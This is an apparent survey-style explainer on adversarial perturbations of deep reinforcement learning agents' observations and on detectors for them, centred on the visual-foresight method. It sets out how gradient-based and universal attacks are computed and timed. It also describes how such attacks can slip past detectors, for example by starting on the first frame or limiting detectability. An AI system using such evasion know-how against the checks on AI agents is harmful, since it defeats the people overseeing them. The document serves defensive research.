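# Detecting adversarial perturbations of the observations given to deep reinforcement learning agents

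## How altered observations mislead an agent, and what a detector must decide

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a large function with adjustable weights, chooses the actions. Such agents play video games, walk simulated robots and steer simulated cars. A small, deliberately computed change to a neural network's input can completely change its output. An attacker who makes such changes to an agent's observations can therefore make it lose a game or fall over without altering the game or the world itself. Detection means trying to notice these changes while the agent is running, early enough for an alarm to be useful.

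### The agent's loop

At each step t, the environment is in a true state s_t and the agent receives an observation o_t. The agent chooses an action a_t using its policy π, a function from observations to actions (or to probabilities over actions). It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state s_(t+1), which depends on the old state and the action. The return is the total reward over one game or a fixed stretch of time.

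Normally the observation is an accurate, if partial, description of the state. In an observation attack, the agent receives an altered observation õ_t while the state s_t stays the same. The standard formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, adds an adversary who may replace each observation with another from an allowed set. The attack does its damage one step later, through the action the agent chooses. For example, an altered image can lead an agent to move a paddle the wrong way and miss the ball.

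The usual test case is the Atari game Pong, played by a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network estimates a Q-value for each available action, which is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the input is a stack of the last four frames, converted to grey, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The agents in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), choose an action once every four frames, or 15 times a second when the game runs at 60 frames a second.

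In control tasks such as Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the agent observes a short list of joint positions and velocities rather than an image. It usually receives only the current readings, and it outputs a list of real numbers that drive the joints.

### How attackers compute the change

Two groups independently showed in 2017 that observation attacks work. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents with three algorithms on four Atari games and altered the input at every step. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, often cut the score by half or more. Saving the altered frame as such an image would round the change away, so the attacker in that experiment has to work downstream of the camera, on the numbers that go into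 the network.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared computed perturbations with random noise on a single Pong agent. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the agent's score, while computed perturbations lowered it at only 0.001 per pixel.

A linear function shows why worst-case changes to the pixels affect the output more than random changes of the same size. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·o, and the perturbation budget ε is the most that any one pixel may move. The worst change shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the output by ε times the sum of all the |w_i|. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, this has the same effect as moving one pixel of average absolute weight by 28 times its full range. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not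 linear, but many are close enough to linear over short distances for the same reasoning to apply.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this rule to a network in a single step. The attacker defines a loss J that grows as the policy moves away from the action it currently ranks highest, computes the gradient of J with respect to every pixel, and sets õ = o + ε · sign(∇_o J). A DQN's choice of the top action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Huang and colleagues first turn the Q-values into probabilities.

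Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the budget. *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark library by Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), uses ten steps of ε/10 by default. More steps usually produce a more damaging perturbation, but not always. In their tests on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, PGD did far more damage than FGSM to an agent trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm, but slightly less to a DQN.

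Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action, rather than the most harmful perturbation within a fixed budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that stays positive until the action changes. The resulting perturbations are very small, but the search is slow. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is too slow for an attacker who must keep up with a running game.

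Tekgul and colleagues compute the perturbation before the attack so that it can be applied in real time. They use a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that misleads the policy on almost any frame. They record the states of one episode, copy the victim's network, and adjust the pattern until it changes the chosen action in at least 95% of the recorded states. Against a Pong DQN, this took between about half a minute and just over two minutes, depending on whether each of the four stacked frames could have its own pattern or all had to share one. Adding the finished pattern takes 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds to compute a new FGSM perturbation and roughly 16 milliseconds available between frames. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the patterns destroyed the agent's performance in eight of nine combinations of game and training algorithm.

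An attacker can also leave most frames unaltered. Kos and Song found that perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect, but computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. They then attacked only when the network predicted high future reward, which in Pong happens shortly before a point is scored. Perturbing about 120 such frames per episode did much more harm than perturbing 125 evenly spaced ones. A detector may therefore face short bursts of perturbation, timed for when a wrong move does the most harm.

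Control tasks are somewhat harder to attack with these methods. The network has no separate action scores to push down, so Tekgul and colleagues lower its estimate of how good the current state is. A lower estimate does not guarantee a worse action, and their attacks needed larger perturbation budgets.

### What the attacker knows and can touch

A white-box attacker has the policy's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places a grey-box attacker between the two. Hiding the weights gives only limited protection. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations against a substitute agent trained on the same game and applied them to the victim. These perturbations were less effective than ones computed from the victim's own weights, and even less effective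 when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games.

Whether the attacker knows about the detector is a separate question, and it matters more for judging detectors. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who has the policy's weights but is unaware of any defence. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an attacker who knows the policy, every deployed defence and the true state in real time. An adaptive attacker uses such knowledge to choose perturbations that both mislead the policy and evade the detector. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents with learned models of their environment, argues for adaptive tests because apparent robustness can depend strongly on the evaluation protocol. A detection rate against an unaware attacker is therefore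 best read as an upper limit on the rate against an adaptive one.

Attacks also differ in which parts of the observation the attacker must be able to change. FGSM computes a perturbation for the whole stack of four frames, but the agent has already stored three of them when the newest arrives. To apply the full perturbation, the attacker has to rewrite the agent's memory. Tekgul and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because an attacker who could do that could overwrite the memory outright and would not need a subtle perturbation. Their attacks instead add a universal pattern to each incoming frame, and the agent stores the altered frames itself.

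This matters for a detector that uses history. If the attacker can alter only the newest frame, three quarters of the stack is still clean at the first attacked decision, and the detector can compare the new frame against it. A few decisions later, the whole stack has been altered.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

At each step, a detector computes a score from the information it has, which may include the current observation, earlier observations and actions, and the policy network. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold H. The detector never has access to the true state s_t, so it cannot check whether the observation õ_t matches it. It has to infer tampering from indirect signs, but unfamiliar observations can show the same signs even when nobody has tampered with them. Such observations may come from a worn sensor, or from an opponent who has learned strange but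 legal moves that defeat this particular agent.

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacked observations that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean observations that do. Lowering the threshold H raises both. The AUROC summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attacked observation scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of alarms raised by attacked observations. Detection delay is the number of steps between the first altered observation and the first alarm. At 15 decisions a second, a delay of 15 steps means the attack goes undetected for one second.

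Evaluating a detector also requires deciding what counts as an attacked observation. Lin and colleagues count only perturbations that changed the agent's action, arguing that including failed attempts could make a detector look better than it is.

A detector's precision, the fraction of its alarms that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked observations and has a false positive rate of 1%. An agent making 15 decisions a second makes 54,000 an hour, so if the detector checks one observation per decision, it will raise about 540 false alarms an hour when there are no attacks.

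| Share of decisions attacked | Attacked per hour | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 540 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 54 | about 49 | about 539 | about 8% |
| 1 in 2 | 27,000 | 24,300 | 270 | about 99% |

With no attack, the detector raises 540 false alarms an hour, or about one every seven seconds. If an attacker alters one decision in a thousand, about 8% of the alarms are real. The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real at that attack rate. The bottom row matches a common way of testing. Lin and colleagues, for example, measured precision with half of all time steps under attack. Precision measured this way is a poor guide to the detector's precision on an agent that is rarely attacked.

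AUROC does not change with the attack rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but cannot be used to predict how many alarms will be false. The detector in the table would typically have an AUROC of about 0.95 or more. For deployment, the relevant figure is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

### Why robust training does not settle the matter

The main alternative to detection is to train the policy so that small perturbations barely change its actions. If that worked fully, there would be little need to detect them, so the need for a detector depends on how close such training comes to that goal.

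*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test, which ran 2,328 differently configured attackers against each training method in each of three control tasks. Under the worst attack, the most resistant HalfCheetah agent's return fell from 4,983 to 4,802, or about 4%. The most resistant agents on the other two tasks lost more, falling from 5,585 to 4,644 (about 17%) on Walker2d and from 2,617 to 1,487 (43%) on Hopper. A detector could therefore prevent little further damage on HalfCheetah, at least within the attack budget tested.

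However, Andam and colleagues report, for each method, the agent that did best under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, report the median of 17 training runs, and their results are worse. With no attack, agents given plain worst-case training earned between 32% and 72% less return than ordinary agents. Their improved method recovers most of that loss, but its agents still lost between about a third and two thirds of their return under the strongest of six attacks.

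Robust training also protects only against the changes it allows for. Tekgul and colleagues found that robustly trained agents weakened at perturbation budgets of 0.05 and above, and that universal perturbations could still ruin such an agent's play in Pong. Sun and colleagues ignored the pixel budget and changed what the image shows, for instance by removing a pedestrian, and defences that had held against ordinary perturbations failed. A robust policy also does not alert the operator when it withstands an attack, so the operator has no reason to look for the attacker.

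A detector can itself lower an agent's return. Mohan and colleagues included a simple detector in their benchmark and concluded that no universally effective defence exists yet. The detector flags observations that look unusual compared with recent ones and replaces each with the last one it did not flag. On a scale where 1 is the undisturbed agent's return, a DQN on LunarLander under FGSM scored 0.79 with no defence and −2.02 with the detector. On a simulated highway, the attacks did not change a soft actor-critic agent's return, but the detector cut it to about a sixth.

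## The state-adversarial formulation and what it leaves out

Robust training and detection both require a precise definition of what the attacker may do. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the formulation most later work uses. It limits how far each observation may differ from the true state, but does not require successive observations to be consistent with each other. An attacker who fully exploits this can do more damage, and also creates inconsistencies that a detector can look for.

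### One step of the model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts in s and follows that policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

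The SA-MDP adds one element, B, to the MDP, giving the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). For each true state s, B(s) is the set of states that the attacker may show the agent in its place. The attacker is a function ν that maps s to one of these states. At each step the agent sees õ = ν(s) and draws its action from π(a|õ). The environment then gives the reward and draws the next state from p(s′|s, a), which depends on the true state s.

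In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues let B(s) contain every observation in which each pixel or sensor reading is within the perturbation budget ε of its true value. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) instead uses non-uniform sets, in which the limit can differ between readings. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ν depends only on the current state and never changes. Gradient attacks such as FGSM fit this assumption because they compute the perturbation from the current input and a frozen network.

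A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also hides the true state from the agent. In a POMDP, each state produces observations with fixed probabilities, but the SA-MDP attacker chooses them based on the policy it is attacking. The SA-MDP also differs from a two-player game, in which an opponent's moves change the true state.

### The worst attacker for a fixed policy

For a fixed policy and a fixed attacker, the value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

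V(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The only change from an ordinary MDP is that the policy receives ν(s) instead of s. To get the value under the worst attacker, replace ν(s) with the most harmful choice in B(s):

V(s) = min over õ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|õ) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for V leads to the correct answer, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

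Finding the worst attacker for a fixed policy amounts to solving an ordinary MDP, because the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the observation õ it shows the agent, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the next state follows with probability Σ_a π(a|õ) p(s′|s, a). A large penalty rules out observations outside B(s). Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so some worst attacker is deterministic and chooses each altered observation without regard to the previous one.

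### Why no policy is best from every state

Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with an environment of three states, S1, S2 and S3, arranged in a circle. The agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns one point for leaving S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

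| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same policy, worst attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, worst attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, worst attack | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Choose at random, worst attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The attacker ruins the normally optimal policy by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in any other state. The last three policies don't depend on the observation, so the attacker cannot affect them.

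An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state. To match the 100 that "always stay" earns from S2 and S3, the agent must stay there even when the attacker shows it S1. But a memoryless agent that always stays when it sees S1 never leaves S1 when the observation is accurate, so it earns 0 from there, while choosing at random earns 50. Therefore, no memoryless policy is optimal from all three states.

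Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would solve the problem. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same example to prove that it does not. To earn reward from S1 when nobody is attacking, an agent with memory must have a positive probability of moving on after it has seen S1 and stayed some number of times. If the true state is S3, an attacker can show the agent S1 the same number of times. The agent stays in S3 each time, then moves on with the same probability and loses reward.

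The agent in S1 and the deceived agent in S3 have identical histories, so no detector could tell them apart without knowing where the agent started. Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that a best policy with memory does exist when the probabilities of the starting states are known.

The conflict in this example arises because the attacker can change which action appears correct. Li and colleagues restrict B(s) to observations that leave the best action unchanged. The policy that is best with no attack is then also best against every permitted attack. A perturbation too small to move the ball in Pong plausibly meets this condition, but an attack that removes a pedestrian from a driving agent's view does not.

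### A bound on the damage and the penalty based on it

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much value the worst attacker can take away. The bound uses the total variation distance D_TV between two action distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. From any starting state, the loss of value is at most

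α · max over s, and over õ in B(s), of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|õ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. Andam and colleagues found that one term of α was missing a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and corrected the constant to 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 times the largest reward.

Either constant makes the bound very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's value is at most 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 100. The corrected bound falls below 100 only if D_TV is below 0.005 everywhere, which means that no permitted observation in any state may change an action's probability by as much as half a percentage point. A DQN always takes its top-ranked action, so its D_TV is either 0 or 1. If the attacker can change that action in even one state, the bound rises to 20,000, which is 200 times the largest possible loss.

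The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for changes in the agent's behaviour within B(s). For control agents that draw their actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s), the penalty is half the largest squared distance between μ(õ) and μ(s) over õ in B(s), scaled by the Gaussian's spread. For a DQN, the penalty applies unless the preferred action keeps a small lead in Q-value over all others throughout B(s).

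Finding the largest change within B(s) exactly is hard. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods, convex relaxation, replaces the network's non-linear parts with simpler bounds to get an upper limit on how much the outputs can change. It can also prove that no permitted perturbation changes a given action. At ε = 1/255, or one grey level, it proved this for every action of a Pong agent, 98.4% of actions in the game BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. Failing to detect an attack within that budget does no immediate harm at these steps.

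Andam and colleagues later derived similar bounds for two other well-known training penalties and found the same D_TV term in each, which helps explain why adding Zhang and colleagues' penalty to these two improves them. They also adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerance, such as 20% of the agent's current return, and lowering it otherwise.

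Worst-case training lowers ordinary returns even in Li and colleagues' restricted model, where it does not have to. They attribute the loss to the training process. Gradient-based training can stop at any policy that small changes do not improve, and training against the strongest attacker creates many such policies with good robustness but low return. Their method varies the attacker's strength to avoid getting stuck at these policies.

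### Learned attackers and agents with memory

Penalizing abrupt changes in the policy does not correct poor long-term choices. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one is safer in fog. To choose well, the agent must plan for errors in its future observations.

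Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned the worst-attacker MDP into a practical attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They used reinforcement learning to train a second neural network to output a perturbation at each step, clipped the perturbation to fit B(s), and rewarded the network with the negative of the agent's reward. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker must be able to run the agent many times.

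The learned attacker did more damage than earlier attacks. An ordinary agent controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had a return of 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest earlier attack, and −872 under the learned attacker. The last return was negative because the robot moved in the wrong direction.

The same paper shows that agents also have weaknesses that don't come from the neural network. In a small grid world, the agent used an exact table instead of a network, and the attacker could only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The attacker still made the agent run into a trap repeatedly.

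Memory helps against this kind of attacker. Once ν is fixed, each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a POMDP. The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on earlier observations and actions. In the grid world, a standard POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the attack. The solver optimized that policy against one fixed attacker, and a new attacker could adapt to it.

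For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues alternate between training the attacker and training the agent, whose network retains information from earlier steps. Memory alone did not reliably help. Under the strongest attack on HalfCheetah, an ordinary agent scored −886 with memory and −660 without it. After alternating training, agents with memory did better than those without it on all four tasks.

Alternating training needs about twice as much interaction with the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by computing the attacker from the agent's value estimates, which is possible because the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which the attacker learns which harmful action to aim for instead of learning a full perturbation. This shortcut helps most with images, where a perturbation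 can consist of thousands of numbers.

Giving both sides memory does not always favour the agent, because the attacker can use it too. Kaplowitz and colleagues solved a short stretch of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions and two similar-looking starting states. The agent's value was 0.857 with no attacker, 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did. Memory recovered about 59% of the loss, which they attribute to the agent detecting manipulation. But in a two-step game they built for the purpose, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. Exact solutions are possible only for short games. In their tests on random games, every two extra steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30.

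### Keeping track of possible true states

An agent can also use its history explicitly, by keeping a set of states it might really be in. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, call this set the belief M_t. It starts as all states within ε of the first observation. After each action, the agent replaces M_t with every state it could have reached from those in M_t, and keeps only those within ε of the new observation. The agent then chooses the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over the remaining states.

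Suppose a robot moves exactly one unit along a line at each step, and ε = 0.3. If its first position reading is 0.0, its true position is between −0.3 and 0.3, so after one step it must be between 0.7 and 1.3. If the next reading is 1.5, the true position must also be between 1.2 and 1.8. Together, these conditions place the robot between 1.2 and 1.3, a range one-sixth as wide as the new reading alone would give.

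For images and other large state spaces, the agent cannot compute the exact set. Sun and Zheng instead train a recurrent network to sample likely true states from past observations and actions. They leave open how well this works against an attacker who deliberately manipulates the belief.

The same procedure can serve as a detector, but ε should then be the sensor's normal error rather than the attacker's budget. With ε set to the budget, the true state always stays in M_t if the attacker respects that budget and the agent knows which transitions are possible, so an alarm triggered by an empty set would never sound. If the sensor's normal error is at most 0.05, a reading of 0.0 followed by a step puts the robot between 0.95 and 1.05. A reading of 1.5 is then impossible without tampering or a fault.

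An attacker can avoid this contradiction by adding 0.3 to every reading from the start. The readings are then 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3, the same as those of an untampered robot that started at 0.3. If the attack begins later, the only inconsistency is a jump of 0.3 when it begins.

### Detection as a test between two distributions

The SA-MDP limits the perturbation of each observation separately, not of the sequence as a whole. Two successive altered observations can each be within ε of the true ones while the change between them is wrong by up to 2ε. An attacker who recomputes an FGSM perturbation for every frame of Pong can therefore make the still background flicker. A universal perturbation, which is the same in every frame, causes no flicker after the first altered frame, but a detector with a model of clean frames can still pick it up.

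In statistical terms, the detector has a history h = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t) and must decide between two explanations. Under the null hypothesis, nobody has altered the observations, and the history comes from a distribution P_0. Under the alternative, an attacker ν is present and the history comes from P_ν. When clean observations show the full state and ρ gives the probabilities of the starting states, the two distributions are:

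P_0(h) = ρ(o_0) · Π_k π(a_k|o_k) · p(o_(k+1)|o_k, a_k)

P_ν(h) = Σ ρ(s_0) · Π_k ν(o_k|s_k) · Π_k π(a_k|o_k) · p(s_(k+1)|s_k, a_k)

The sum runs over every sequence of true states that could have produced the observations, and ν(o|s) is the probability that the attacker shows the agent o when the true state is s. In both formulas, the products run over the steps in the history.

If the detector knew ν, the best test at any given false positive rate would raise an alarm when P_ν(h)/P_0(h) exceeds a threshold. The policy terms π(a_k|o_k) appear in both distributions and cancel, so once the detector has all the observations, the agent's actions are useful only for predicting what should happen next. Tekgul and colleagues propose a detector that ignores the observations and compares the agent's pattern of actions in the current episode with its pattern in clean ones. Ignoring the observations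 discards information in principle, but a handful of action frequencies are much easier to learn than a distribution over images.

ν is rarely known, so the detector usually tests only whether the history is unlikely under P_0. A natural score for each new observation is −log p(o_(t+1)|o_t, a_t), which is high when the observation is unlikely. If a dynamics model predicts the next observation with normally distributed errors of constant variance, this score equals the squared prediction error up to a scaling factor and an additive constant.

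For any test on the history, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is at most the total variation distance D_TV(P_0, P_ν). *Illusory Attacks* (2022) measures detectability with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, and trains attackers to keep it below a chosen limit. This also limits D_TV, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence over a whole episode is 0.02, D_TV is at most 0.1, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch no more than 11% of attacked episodes.

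In pixel games, this limit often matters little. Sun and Zheng point out that adding small amounts of noise to each pixel mostly produces frames that the game could never display. A detector that knew P_0 exactly would catch almost all of them, so actual detectors fail mainly because their models of clean play are imperfect. In control tasks with noisy sensors, clean and altered readings can overlap, and then even a perfect model would miss some attacks.

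Which attacks a detector can find also depends on what it compares. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies attacks on an agent in a power system and tests whether the clean and altered observations from an episode come from different distributions. It splits a clean episode into two samples to measure the difference to expect without an attack. Comparing pooled observations ignores their order, so it would miss an attacker who shows ordinary observations at the wrong times. The paper also compares the size of the changes between successive observations, which can reveal some of these attacks.

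## Comparing the frame the agent sees with a predicted frame

To judge whether a new observation is unlikely, a detector needs a prediction to compare it with. Lin and colleagues built such a detector, called visual foresight, for agents that play games from images. A neural network predicts the current frame from the last few frames and actions. The detector checks whether the policy would act the same way on the predicted frame as on the frame the agent received.

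### From past frames to an alarm

Before each decision, the prediction network takes the last m frames and the m actions that went with them, and outputs a predicted frame ô_t. Lin and colleagues took its design from a 2015 video-prediction network by Oh and colleagues. An encoder compresses the frames into a list of features f, a middle layer combines the features with the action, and a decoder turns the result into an image.

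In simplified form, the middle layer computes W_3(W_1 f ⊙ W_2 a), where f is the list of features, a marks the action taken, the three W's are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Multiplication lets the effect of an action depend on the frame. For example, the effect of pressing "up" can depend on whether the paddle is already at the top of the screen. If the layer added the action to the features instead, pressing "up" would change them by the same amount whatever the frame showed.

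The policy then runs twice, once on the received frame o_t and once on the predicted frame ô_t. The score is the L1 distance between the two action distributions:

D = Σ_a |π(a|ô_t) − π(a|o_t)|

This is twice the total variation distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds the threshold H. Suppose a policy has three actions and gives them these probabilities:

| Frame given to the policy | Up | Stay | Down | Distance from the predicted frame's row |
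|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | – |
| Received, clean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 |
| Received, attacked | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.83 + 0.83 + 0.00 = 1.66 |

Any threshold H between 0.04 and 1.66 separates the clean frame from the attacked one. An operator could choose H by recording D during clean play and picking a value that D exceeds on only 1% of frames. This procedure requires no examples of attacks, so the detector is not tied to one way of computing perturbations. The detector also leaves the policy unchanged.

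### Why the detector compares actions

Ordinary prediction errors can easily be larger than the perturbation, so comparing the two frames pixel by pixel, though simpler, can miss an attack. If the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.003, the mean squared difference between the clean and altered frames is at most 0.000009. Suppose the predictor's only error is to place a ball of 2 × 2 pixels one pixel too far to the left. If the ball differs from the background by half the brightness range, four of the 7,056 pixels are wrong by 0.5. The mean squared error is then about 0.00014, or 16 times as much as the attack can cause.

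If the predicted frame puts the ball one pixel out of place, the policy's best action usually stays the same, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation specifically to change that action. A detector that compares the policy's actions on the two frames also ignores perturbations that don't affect the agent's behaviour.

This choice can lead to missed attacks and false alarms. A policy that always takes its top-ranked action can switch actions after a very small change in its probabilities. If a perturbation turns (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) into (0.44, 0.46, 0.10), the top action changes, but the distance is only 0.04, the same as for the clean frame in the table. Such a switch usually does little harm, because the policy rates the two actions as almost equally good. False alarms can occur when something unpredictable happens, such as a new enemy appearing at the edge of the screen. The policy may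 rightly react to the enemy in the received frame, and the detector then flags the frame as an attack.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. For a DQN, the detector first has to convert the Q-values to probabilities, for example with a softmax. If three actions have Q-values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.97, the softmax gives each a probability of about one third. Swapping the top two Q-values changes the action, but the distance between the two distributions is only 0.013.

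Tekgul and colleagues, who later re-implemented the detector, describe a different score that avoids the conversion. It compares the predicted frame's Q-value for the action the agent is about to take with its Q-value for the best action. They set the threshold at 0.01.

### The Atari experiment

Lin and colleagues tested visual foresight on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, ChopperCommand and MsPacman. For each game, they trained three DQN agents from different random starting weights and used the agents' play to collect one million training frames for the predictor. During collection, the agents took a random action 30% of the time, which added situations a skilled agent would rarely reach. They trained the predictor to predict one step ahead, then three, then five.

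The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (a form of PGD) and Carlini and Wagner's method. All three had a perturbation budget of 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level. The attacker altered each frame with probability one half, and only perturbations that changed the agent's action counted as attacks.

They compared visual foresight with three detectors designed for image classifiers, each of which looks at a single frame:

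- Feature squeezing smooths the frame with a 2 × 2 median filter and checks whether the network's output changes. The idea is that smoothing removes the perturbation but leaves the objects in place. In a shrunken Pong frame, however, the ball is only a pixel or two wide, so the filter may remove it too.
- The autoencoder compresses the frame and reconstructs it. It had the same architecture and amount of training data as the frame predictor, but without the layer that combines features with actions.
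- The dropout detector switches off a random 20% of the inputs to the network's last layers and runs the policy 30 times on the same frame. If the outputs vary widely, it treats the frame as suspicious. Results changed little once the number of runs exceeded 20.

Visual foresight compared favourably with all three baselines in every game and under every attack in Lin and colleagues' precision–recall curves. One likely reason is that the baselines start from the frame under suspicion, so any perturbation that survives the smoothing or reconstruction can still affect the comparison. The frame predictor never receives the current frame, so a perturbation confined to that frame cannot affect the prediction.

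Newer detectors from image classification have not clearly solved the problem. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two of them, EPS-AD and Layer Regression, on 1,000 altered states from each of several attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. The paper reports that its own attack evades both effectively.

Visual foresight also detects attacks better when its predictions are more accurate. Lin and colleagues found this in Pong by running the detector with six versions of the predictor, saved between 40,000 and 640,000 training iterations. They therefore expect the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics better than open settings, where appearances vary widely and the next frame is harder to predict.

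### When the earlier frames are altered too

The predicted frame is a useful reference only if it is close to the clean one, but the attacker may also have altered the frames used to make the prediction. If a predictor uses three past frames and the attacker alters each independently with probability one half, all three are clean only one time in eight. Lin and colleagues argue that this matters little because the attacker computed the perturbations to mislead the policy, so they should have little effect on a different network trained for a different task. Their plots support this for the attacks they ran, since the distance between the action distributions remained a useful signal through periods of 200 consecutive attacked frames.

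Those attacks compute a new perturbation for each frame. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every frame, which makes it harder for this method to detect. Most of a Pong frame is background that doesn't move, so an accurate predictor must learn to copy unchanging pixels from one frame to the next. If it also copies the attacker's pattern, the predicted and received frames contain the same perturbation. The policy then makes the same mistake on both, so the distance stays small.

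Whether this happens depends on the predictor. A detailed model may preserve a faint pattern that an encoder would lose by compressing the frames heavily. So although greater accuracy improved detection in the experiment, it could make a universal perturbation harder to detect.

The agent's stack of four frames creates another problem, even if the predictor removes the pattern completely. In Tekgul and colleagues' re-implementation, the detector predicts only the newest frame and combines it with the three frames already in memory. After three attacked steps, all three stored frames contain the pattern, so the observed and predicted stacks share three quarters of the perturbation. The detector has its best chance of catching an attack in the first few altered frames, and an attacker who starts with the first frame of the game removes that chance.

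Tekgul and colleagues found that some universal perturbations still ruined the play of agents protected by visual foresight. However, they measured only returns, so it is unclear whether the defense missed the attacks or the agents chose poor actions after an alarm.

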